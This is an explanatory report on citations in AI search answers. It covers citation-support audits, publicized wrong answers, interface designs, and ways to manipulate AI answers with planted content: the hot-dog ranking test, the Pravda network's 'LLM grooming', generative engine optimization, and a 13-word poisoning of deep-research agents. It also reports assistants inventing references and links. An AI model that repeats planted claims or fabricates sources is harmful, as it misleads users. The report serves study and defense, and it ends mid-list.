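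The model predicts a citation number the same way it predicts any other word. A model that learned in training that cooked rice keeps for a day may write that and add the number of whichever page seems to fit best, even if that page gives no time limit. Software can easily reject a number that matches no page, but detecting a valid number that points to the wrong page takes a much closer check. A model that writes out a full web address instead of a number can invent the address.

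Another design adds the links after the model has written its answer. Separate software looks for a page to go with each sentence, often by comparing embeddings. The software may link a sentence to a page that contradicts it, because similar wording produces similar embeddings even when the claims conflict. For example, "cooked rice keeps for one day" and "cooked rice keeps for four days" have very similar embeddings. Some systems therefore have a second model check whether the passage supports the sentence, but this takes time and the second model can also make mistakes.

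A system can also pick out quotations first and write the answer only from them. Software can search the page for the exact words, so an invented quotation is easy to catch. But a real quotation can mislead without its context, for instance if "keeps for four days" comes from a paragraph about common mistakes. The model may also add information that isn't in the quotations when it turns them into prose. And if the answer depends on comparing several pages, there may be no single passage to quote.

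### Google's account of its links

In November 2026, Google described how it chooses links for AI Overviews and AI Mode in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners. Schwartz (2026) quotes the steps at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The process starts with the ranked search results. For an AI Overview, Google checks that these results are relevant and gives the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. It writes a response from what it found, "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Google calls this corroboration.

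In the last step, Google's systems decide which supporting links to show, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and diverse sources. A page that supports the answer may go unlinked because the screen is full or similar pages already have links.

Because the model gets snippets, it can miss a warning elsewhere on the page, as in the earlier takeaway rice example. The order of the steps suggests that Google finds at least some links after the text is written, although the wording would also fit a model that cites as it writes.

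The document also covers checks before a response appears, ongoing evaluation, and what site owners can do when Google misattributes their content. RESONEO's summary of earlier Google documentation lists a grounding check that runs after the model writes its answer. Readers can learn how well such checks work only from outside tests.

### A supporting page may not be the page the model used

A cited page can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. Suppose the model writes the one-day limit for rice from memory, and the software then finds a government page that gives the same limit. A reader can use the link to check the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from. A page can also help produce a claim without being cited, as can happen with the Reddit threads that ChatGPT consults but doesn't cite.

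Web Guide offers a rare chance to compare what a system reads with what it shows, because Google prints some of the numbers on the page. For the query "what is a sd card", RESONEO counted 45 candidate pages. Google stated that it had analyzed 21 of them closely and selected 12, which it showed as results. The written text cited 14 pages, including six that were not among the visible results. That leaves three of the 21 pages that the model had read and summarized but that were neither shown nor cited.

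That is a single query on an experimental product. Outsiders can no longer make the same comparison for AI Overviews. In February 2026, the data Google sent to the browser still included a list of pages behind each Overview, according to RESONEO, but by July Google had stopped sending the list.

Someone checking a fact only needs to know whether the cited page supports the claim. Which sources the model used matters more to someone trying to explain an error, or to a publisher who wants credit for its work. Testing which sources the model used requires control of its input, so audits of commercial products almost always measure support.

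### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose an answer has ten statements and 12 citations. Nine of the citations fully support seven of the statements. The other three citations are attached to two more statements but don't support them, and the last statement has no citation. Recall is the share of statements with full support, which is 7/10, or 70%. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, which is 9/12, or 75%.

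Each number is easy to raise without making the answer more useful. Deleting the three bad links would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 70%, but the reader would have no more support than before. Attaching every page to every sentence could raise recall, but precision would fall sharply and the reader would have to search a dozen pages for each claim.

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang introduced these measures to AI search in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They had people check answers from four early services: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Bing Chat had the best precision, at 89.5%, but its recall was only 58.7%, so most of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to, but many of its sentences lacked full support. Answers that people rated as more fluent and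 useful tended to have worse citations. One likely reason is that text copied closely from its sources is easy to verify but awkward to read.

These results are now history. Neeva closed its search engine that same year, and the other companies have replaced their models many times.

### A check of 98,020 claims

The study by Xu and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the largest recent check of AI Overviews, covering 7,491 from spring 2026. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split the Overviews into claims, checked the claims using the full text of every cited page, and gave each one of five verdicts.

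| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict about it | 1.4% |

The last three verdicts add up to the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported. An Overview was much more likely to add something its sources didn't mention than to contradict them. A contradiction is probably worse for a reader, since the correct information was on a page that Google linked to.

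The 11.0% depends on which claims count as unsupported. Including those rated "vague" would raise it to 15.4%. One vague claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, and the show's usual length. In the other direction, a claim rated "ambiguous" can have a source that fully supports it. For example, an Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, while *The Hollywood Reporter* gave 2023.

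The method's biggest known limitation is that the researchers didn't collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so a fact that came only from a YouTube video would be judged omitted. Of the 9,449 claims judged omitted or incorrect, 5,658 were in Overviews that linked to at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all 5,658 claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

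That assumption is too generous even as a lower limit. If a YouTube video supported a claim that another cited page contradicted, the sources would conflict, and the claim would still count as unsupported. Excusing only the omitted claims gives a rate of about 6.7%.

The problem with live weather data, described earlier, makes the climate category look bad, with only 48.2% of claims supported, but it has little effect on the total. Climate supplied 128 of the Overviews. If these contained an average number of claims, excluding them would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims only to about 10%. School closure notices similarly lowered support in jobs and education, where it rose from 76.9% to 87.7% once the researchers excluded such searches.

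Two people checked samples of the model's work. In 100 Overviews, the model had extracted 1,379 claims, 24 of them faulty, and missed 273 other facts. Nobody knows whether the missed facts were better or worse supported than the extracted claims. The two checkers also reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two, both of which were too lenient.

The model seems reliable when it calls a claim unsupported, since the checkers agreed with all 60 of those verdicts. There is less evidence about claims it might have wrongly passed. "Clear" verdicts make up most of the data, but the checkers looked at only 20 of them and found one error. If 5% of the "clear" claims were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%.

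### Support by topic and source quality

Cited pages supported claims most often in health (94.8%), followed by politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%), though the health figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to topics where errors could do harm. They also note that these topics have plenty of authoritative text, which could produce the same pattern without stricter standards.

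The researchers report that source quality and support for the claim are largely independent, but they don't give a correlation, and their averages by topic suggest some relationship. The five topics with the best support (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six whose sources scored highest for reliability. Shopping and technology did worse on both. Topic averages can't establish whether quality and support are related, because the topic itself could affect both.

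### Checking only the linked passage

A much higher figure has had more publicity. In June, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentioned a recent study that found AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and included facts that their cited sources didn't support. The description matches a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*, which *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) described in April.

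Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It entered the questions into Google in late 2025, when the Overviews ran on a Gemini 2 model, and again in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Oumi used one model to judge whether each Overview answered the question correctly, and another, which it had built, to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

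Oumi could assess 1,609 Overviews from the second round. About 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Of the 4,876 separate claims, 33% lacked support, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found.

Much of the gap probably comes from how much text each team checked. Many of Google's links lead to a specific passage, and Oumi compared the claims only with those passages. If an Overview gives a scientist's birth date and birthplace, but the linked passage has only the date, Oumi would count the birthplace as unsupported even if it appeared in the next paragraph. Xu and colleagues would have found it there. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text from the pages, or other pages altogether.

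Oumi tested passages from the linked websites, not the whole pages, but press reports didn't make this clear. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* reproduces a *New York Times* passage that called more than half of the accurate answers "ungrounded", meaning that they linked to websites that didn't completely support them.

Support also appeared to get worse between the two rounds of the test. The share of Overviews that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, while the share that were correct rose from 89% to 94%. Webb gives the 37% and 56% as shares of all the Overviews compared, though The Decoder reported them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

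The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but it is based on only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and passages in both rounds, and those may not be typical. The cause is also unclear. Gemini 3 may have added more unsupported detail, or Google may have begun linking to shorter passages, which would lower the measured support even if the full pages supported the answers just as well.

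Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. It objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. It said it preferred a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. That fairly addresses the errors, but not whether the questions are realistic. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge, and its published check of that judge covered only 25 accurate Overviews.

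### Medical answers

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, by Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), introduced SourceCheckup, a system that splits a model's medical answer into statements, fetches the sources the model cited, and has another model judge whether they support each statement. The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors who independently checked a sample largely agreed with the system's judgments.

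Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Several models couldn't search the web and cited sources from memory, so some of the web addresses they gave didn't exist. GPT-4o with web search is the closest match to an AI search answer. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement.

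Xu and colleagues mistakenly cite the range from 50% to 90% as a share of statements, which makes the results look considerably worse than they were.

### News answers

Tests on news have often measured whether an assistant credits the right publisher, rather than whether the cited page supports the claim. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

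The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. The tools seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools invented links. Others linked to a copy of the article on another site, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company.

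This test differs from a test of support because a link to a copy credits the wrong publisher, even though the copy supports the text by containing every word of the excerpt. The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it. The 60% figure is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 were bad at tracing a text to its origin, but it isn't an estimate of how often their ordinary answers lacked support.

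The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used more natural questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

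Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. The broadcasters counted missing and misleading attributions as sourcing problems, along with links that didn't support a claim, so an answer could fail on sourcing even if everything in it was true and a reader could have confirmed it elsewhere.

### Why the rates differ so much

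| Study | What it counted | What it checked against | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Sentences | The pages cited for that sentence | 48.5% |
| SourceCheckup (GPT-4o with search) | Statements | The sources given | about 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims | Full text of all cited pages | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Whole Overviews | Full text of all cited pages | 58.1% |
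| Webb | Claims | Linked passages only | 33% |
| EBU and BBC | Whole answers | Journalists' judgment of the sourcing | 31% |
| Tow Center | Requests to identify an article | The actual article | over 60% |

The rate of unsupported material depends heavily on whether you count claims or whole answers. The two rows for Xu and colleagues describe the same data, in which only 11.0% of claims lacked support but 58.1% of Overviews contained at least one such claim, because the average Overview made about 13 claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, about 22% of Overviews (0.89^13) would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in certain answers. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

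Both studies of AI Overviews found that more than half of Overviews included something the checked text didn't support, so their results are closer by this measure than they first appear. But the Overviews Oumi checked contained only about three claims each, so its failure rate per claim was much higher than the other study's.

The results also depend on how much text a claim is checked against. Liu, Zhang and Liang checked each sentence against its own links, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited. The first test is stricter and closer to what a reader expects when clicking the link beside a sentence. The 11.0% figure is more useful to someone willing to read all the cited pages, and Oumi's 33% to someone who looks only at the passage Google highlights.

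Accepting support from any cited page also favors systems that cite a lot. An assistant that cites ten pages has more chances to include one that mentions a given fact than an assistant that cites two, even if it represents its sources no more carefully. The number of references varies widely between products. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked nine assistants 30 questions several times each in July 2025. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek 2.1, while Claude gave exactly ten every time, which the researchers attribute to a fixed limit.

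The questions also differ. Half of the trending searches in Xu and colleagues' study were about sports, where many pages report the same score. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts that few pages mention. Medical answers often combine several facts in one piece of advice, and a source may support only some of them.

The studies tested different products at different times, and the companies have since replaced the models behind the SourceCheckup, Tow Center and EBU results. Those results are therefore weak evidence about assistants at the end of 2026.

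## Wrong answers that reached the public, and what went wrong

Most unsupported claims in AI search answers go unreported because they are unremarkable. The wrong answers that became news were absurd or dangerous. People traced several of them to specific pages, and those cases show which step of the process failed.

### Jokes read literally

In May 2024, days after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, people began sharing strange answers from it. Google answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" by recommending some every day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed a version that suggested one to three rocks per day and traced the idea to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

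Google explained the error in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and hardly any serious page discussed it. A geology software company had republished the satire on its website, and the Overview "faithfully linked" to that copy. This answer would have scored well on the measures in the previous section because the cited page supported it. The failure came earlier, when the system tried to answer a nonsensical question and accepted the page as a source. The copy may also have been harder to recognize as a joke than the original, since a geology company's website looks like a reasonable source on rocks.

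The other famous answer, which came from an old joke on Reddit, suggested adding nontoxic glue to pizza to stop the cheese from sliding off. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of the odd answers came from spoof comments posted a decade earlier. The likely explanation is that the comment ranked well because it addressed the exact problem, and the model then treated it as advice. A lack of good pages can't explain the error, because the web is full of advice about pizza. A reader of the whole thread could have judged the comment by its tone and the replies, but a short extract may include neither.

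Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting the use of satire and humor, and restricting user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to the marketing company BrightEdge, the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed these figures and said BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of queries.

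In June 2024, The Verge reported that the glue advice still appeared when someone asked how much glue to add to pizza. That wording implies glue belongs on pizza, so pages that mention the joke are probably the best match for it.

### What a single case can show

A confirmed wrong answer proves that a failure is possible, and if the query, answer and source are all known, it can also show how the failure happened. Publicly shared examples can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because people share the funniest answers and ignore the rest. Google also said that some people seemed to be inventing searches to provoke errors.

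Even a tiny failure rate would produce plenty of examples. If Google showed a billion AI Overviews a day and one in ten million was absurd (both figures are invented), 100 absurd answers would appear every day. Publicly shared examples can also understate the problem, since few people would notice a slightly wrong date or bother to share it. Estimating how often answers are wrong requires a sample chosen without regard to whether they are right, as in the audits described in the previous section.

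In 2024, Google reported that it had found a content policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that brought up an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content. It isn't an error rate, because an answer can be wrong without breaking any policy.

Screenshots are also easy to fake. Google said many of those in circulation were fake, including some showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. Getting a different answer from a repeat search doesn't prove a screenshot is fake, because the answer may have changed since it was taken.

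### A sound source misread

Aral and colleagues describe a Google answer, found by the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, that reversed the result of a medical study. The answer linked having an abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and a 2.4-fold risk of postpartum hemorrhage (severe bleeding after birth). The study had found these higher risks in women who did not have an abortion.

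Here the search found a relevant study, but the model attached the right numbers to the wrong group, either when it read the study or when it wrote the answer. A study that compares two groups mentions both throughout, often in the same sentence, which may make them easy to swap. Aral and colleagues don't include the search query or any response from Google, so it isn't clear whether a leading question contributed or whether Google corrected the answer.

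A reliability score could not have prevented this error, because the source was sound. Comparing embeddings would probably have missed it too, as with the conflicting rice limits in the previous section. To catch the error, a second model or a reader would have had to notice which group had the higher risk.

### Missing context

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of health advice in AI Overviews. It had run a range of medical searches and shown the answers to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarizes several of their objections:

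- **Pancreatic cancer:** An Overview advised patients to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment.
- **Cancer screening:** An Overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, said was wrong.
- **Mental health:** The charity Mind said some answers about psychosis and eating disorders could discourage people from seeking help.

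In the best-documented case, the Overview answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests with a mass of numbers and little explanation. It did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that people with liver disease might compare their results with those numbers, conclude they were healthy and put off a follow-up appointment.

Google removed the AI Overviews for two queries about normal test ranges, one for liver blood tests and one for liver function tests. Two days after The Guardian reported the removal, Gizmodo found ordinary search excerpts in their place (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*). But slightly reworded versions of the questions could still bring up an AI Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.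 Two queries are also a very small share of medical queries, 44.1% of which triggered an AI Overview in an analysis of 146 million results pages cited by Search Engine Journal.

Google disputed much of the investigation. It said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that its own clinicians had found the information in many instances "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Google and its critics could both be right about the liver tests, because every number in the answer might match a good source and still mislead a patient to whom that range doesn't apply. The system may have dropped the warning when it cut pages into extracts, or the model may have dropped it when shortening them, but the published accounts don't show which.

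The wording of a question can also lead to an answer that leaves out context. Aral and colleagues report that when someone searched for "beneficial effects of nicotine", Google listed improved mood, better concentration, reduced appetite and less muscle tension. The list answers the question as worded, but a reader who wanted to know whether nicotine is good for them would learn nothing about the harms.

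In November 2026, Liver UK joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in an open letter to the UK's minister for AI. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

### Few pages, or mostly bad ones

Some answers go wrong because the web has little or nothing reliable on the subject. Aral and colleagues describe a test question about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which doesn't exist. The AI search engines Perplexity and Arc confidently explained the theory, with graphs and bogus references. No source could have supported the explanation, so the systems should have replied that they had found nothing.

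Other subjects have plenty of pages, but most of them promote one side. In August 2025, the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability asked five AI services from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Perplexity and xAI whether an abortion pill could be reversed. The services routinely sent users to a hotline that promotes an unproven and potentially dangerous treatment, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal*.

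Campaign for Accountability (2025) thinks the likely reason is the number of pages promoting the treatment. Some medical authorities have published warnings about it, but a study had found more than 500 anti-abortion pregnancy centers promoting it on their websites. The group did not test this explanation, but it fits the experiments described earlier, in which models came to favor a claim simply because it was repeated several times.

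### Why these subjects are easy to capture

A search engine ranks the pages that exist, so a poor page can rank near the top when there are few good ones. If a model reads ten pages for each question and the web has 200 good pages on the subject, a planted page must outrank at least 191 of them to be read. If there are only three good pages, the planted page will be among the ten as long as it is in the index and meets any minimum standard. It then makes up a quarter of the relevant pages the model reads.

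The later steps offer little protection. Query fan-out normally widens the search, but when few pages cover a subject, every version of the question may lead back to the same page. The model probably learned little about the subject in training either, so it has little other information that could contradict the page.

An AI system can lack good sources on a subject that is well covered for human readers, because some sites block AI crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a study which found that reputable news sites were more likely to block them than sites containing misinformation were.

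### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily one person could exploit such a gap. Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. It ranked Germain first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other reporters on the list were either invented or real people who had agreed to take part.

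Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google's answers copied the page almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may not have found the page yet. Gizmodo points out that the topic had no measurable search interest, which made it easy for a single page to dominate.

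When Gizmodo later asked the question, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT also dropped the claim, and when pressed it attributed the story to a misleading or humorous source. These corrections may have come from new filters, or from the news coverage, which gave the systems pages debunking the ranking. They dealt with a claim that had become famous, but Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for that ranking during their conversation, an AI Overview presented the officers as real.

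Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer Germain saw still named Germain. Germain attributes this to the BBC report and several blog posts, which had repeated the original claim, although the BBC report said it was false. If so, the first page on a subject no one else has covered has an advantage, and debunking a claim can help spread it. But one failed attempt is weak evidence for this.

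The same approach works for commercial claims. Germain found AI answers that falsely called a brand of cannabis gummies "free from side effects". Answers recommending hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting those businesses.

### The Pravda network

Governments can publish on a much larger scale than one reporter. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant to feed AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

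NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 responses. In 56 responses, or 12%, they linked directly to articles on the network's sites.

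Later the same year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and found that the chatbots repeated disinformation much less often, in 5% of responses. About 8% of responses referred to the network's sites, and the chatbot usually warned that the source was unverified or disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that a shortage of good pages explained the results better than successful grooming did.

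The two studies' figures differ far more for repeated claims (33% and 5%) than for links to the network (12% and 8%). The prompts probably explain much of this. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its result measures how chatbots handle hostile or misleading requests, and is a poor guide to what an ordinary user is likely to see. Repeating a claim also doesn't prove that the chatbot got it from the network, because Russian state media and social media accounts spread many of the same stories.

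A problem remains on some subjects even by the smaller figures. One is the war in Ukraine, where Vykopal and colleagues also found assistants citing disinformation sites. All the models in these studies are now old.

### Generative engine optimization

Companies can also try to increase their visibility in AI answers by rewriting their own pages. *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) named this practice generative engine optimization and reported that it could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Marketers often present that figure as a promise of higher rankings in ChatGPT.

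*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) explains that the experiment measured only how much of an answer GPT-3.5 credited to a single page, with passages later in the answer counting for less. For each query, the researchers gave the model the top five Google results, one of which they had rewritten using one of nine methods. An average page's share was 19.3% before rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search rankings, lowered it to 17.7%.

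Because the model had already received all five pages, the test couldn't show whether rewriting helps a page get found. It didn't measure clicks either. Since the five shares always added up to 100%, one page could gain only if others lost. Adding source references to pages raised the fifth-place page's share by 115% and lowered the first-place page's share by 30%.

An AI answer may quote one page at length and still reach the conclusion of another. In the experiment described earlier, Wan and colleagues found that adding scientific references to a page did not make a model's answer more likely to match that page's conclusion.

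Martinez reviewed 45 studies published up to July 2026. A page's relevance to the question and its position in the model's input had the most reproducible effects, while general writing tricks often failed in new settings. Gains could shrink when competitors used the same methods, and some rewrites that attracted citations made a page harder to retrieve. None of the studies showed a lasting effect across several services on whether a page gets found or on what readers do afterward.

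In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test under more realistic conditions in November. For each of 80 fictional brands, they published an original product page and five versions rewritten by different methods. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank the products. By chance, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The most successful method, which repeatedly revises the text according to how models rank it, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

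Three features of the test made large effects more likely. The researchers supplied the page addresses, so the models didn't have to find the pages. The products in each set had the same specifications and almost the same price, so the models had little besides the wording to judge by. The winning method had also used feedback from ChatGPT's rankings before the test. Even so, the results varied. ChatGPT ranked the winning method first for 74% of brands with the links in one order and for 94% with the order reversed. A Claude model that received the same text directly usually ranked that method last and preferred the original.

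The study also shows how optimization can reduce accuracy. An automatic check flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. The flagged descriptions included all 80 written by the method that adds statistics.

Optimized pages already on the web may have a similar weakness. *GEO-Flag* (2026), which describes a system for detecting such pages, estimates that more than 65% of their links have low verifiability, with a higher share on pages that Gemini's search returned.

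### Do the defenses work?

PPC Land (2026) reported that Google reworded its spam rules on May 15, 2026, to cover AI answers explicitly. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and it can lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. Google says it was already enforcing these rules, according to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), but they did not stop the hot-dog page in February.

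Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that Google began rolling out a spam update in June but has not explained how it will detect attempts to manipulate AI answers. No published test compares the number of planted claims in AI Overviews before and after either this update or the changes of May 2024. Low rates of Reddit links in spring 2026 are consistent with Google's limits on user-generated content, but they don't show that the answers became more accurate.

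Demoting a site is also a poor remedy when someone plants a claim on an otherwise useful site. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied this problem in tools that run many searches and write a long report. The tools repeatedly retrieved the same forum and encyclopedia pages. On some topics, a single user-written page appeared in as many as 48% of the searches.

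The researchers simulated adding a short recommendation to one of these pages without changing the live web. With as few as 13 added words, the three open-source tools they tested cited the planted text in 38% to 51% of reports.

They then tried three defenses. Removing all user-generated pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Neither screening pages with a language model nor checking the finished reports for suspicious claims reliably identified the planted text. A planted recommendation looks much like a real one, so a filter strict enough to catch it would probably remove honest advice as well.

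Zhang and colleagues measured only how often the research tools from OpenAI and Google cited user-generated pages. They did not attack the tools, because that would have meant planting text where real users might see it. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the Google tool's citations and a much smaller share of the OpenAI tool's, which suggests that Google's tool is more exposed but doesn't show that the attack would succeed.

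## How sources are shown on the screen

Readers who see that a recommendation comes from one forum post can discount it, even if no filter caught the post. How easily they can do that depends on the links, labels and previews on the screen. When Ouyang and Narechania compared nine chat assistants in July 2025, all nine put links or markers in the text of the answer. Six also showed sources in a sidebar, five below the answer and two above it.

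### What each form lets a reader check

A list at the end of an answer shows which pages the system cites, but not which sentence each page supports. Someone who doubts the one-day limit for cooked rice may have to open every page on the list. Cards beside the text usually show each page's title and site, and sometimes a short extract. Readers can easily see whether the sources are health agencies or forums, but they still have to match the cards to sentences unless the software places each card next to the sentence it supports.

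Numbered markers show which source goes with which sentence. A link next to a sentence does the same and can also show the site's name. Both are ambiguous when a sentence makes two claims. If a marker follows "eat rice within a day and reheat it only once", the cited page may support both claims or just one.

A hover preview appears when the reader points at a link, and typically shows the page's title or site. That is enough to judge the source, but the reader can confirm the claim from the preview only if it includes the relevant passage. Phones have no pointer, so Google and OpenAI describe their previews as desktop features.

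Readers can check a claim most quickly when its link opens the page at the relevant passage and highlights it. If the site has since rewritten the passage, the browser opens the page at the top. Linking to a passage is easier in stored documents because they don't change without warning. In an Adobe assistant that answers from both files and the web, citations to files open at the highlighted passage, while web citations only open the page, according to Adobe's *Review citations and source content*.

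### One answer in four products

Suppose an assistant gives this answer: "Eat refrigerated rice within a day. Some American guidance allows four days. Freezing it in flat portions keeps the texture better." A British health page supports the first sentence, an American one supports the second, and no page supports the third. Each product would show the sources roughly as follows.

| Product | Next to the sentence | The wider set of sources |
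|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | A link or link icon, with a preview or a group of links on hover | Cards to the right of the answer on a computer |
| AI Mode | The same | Further links at the end of some answers |
| ChatGPT | A marker for one or more pages, with a preview on hover | A Sources button, when available |
| Perplexity | A numbered marker | A button that opens a panel of source cards |

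Android Central's *Google exec shares an AI Mode change for sources* describes the change that introduced grouped links in Google's products. The Perplexity details come from AI Design Patterns, an unofficial website that documents interface designs.

In all four products, the reader could open a link to check each of the first two sentences. The third would probably have no link, and nothing would warn the reader that it lacked support. Perplexity comes closest to helping, because a reader can select any passage and choose "Check sources", but the option is hidden until then, so a skeptical reader may never find it.

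One marker in a ChatGPT answer can stand for several pages, according to *Citation pills*, technical documentation from the data vendor cloro. The Sources panel contains both cited pages and "other relevant links", so a page listed there may not support anything in the answer. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer and to see when it was published.

The list has also become harder to find for some users. ChatGPT search launched with a Sources button below the response, as shown in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. In August 2026, some users had to open a three-dot menu to reach the button, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026). But by November, OpenAI was also testing results that consisted only of web links (Schwartz, *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*,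 2026).

### Google's changes in 2026

On May 6, Budaraju announced five changes to AI Overviews and AI Mode:

- **Inline links:** More links appear next to the text they relate to. In an answer about cycling the California coast, for example, a touring guide might appear beside the point about terrain.
- **Hover previews:** On a computer, pointing at an inline link shows information such as the site's name or the page's title.
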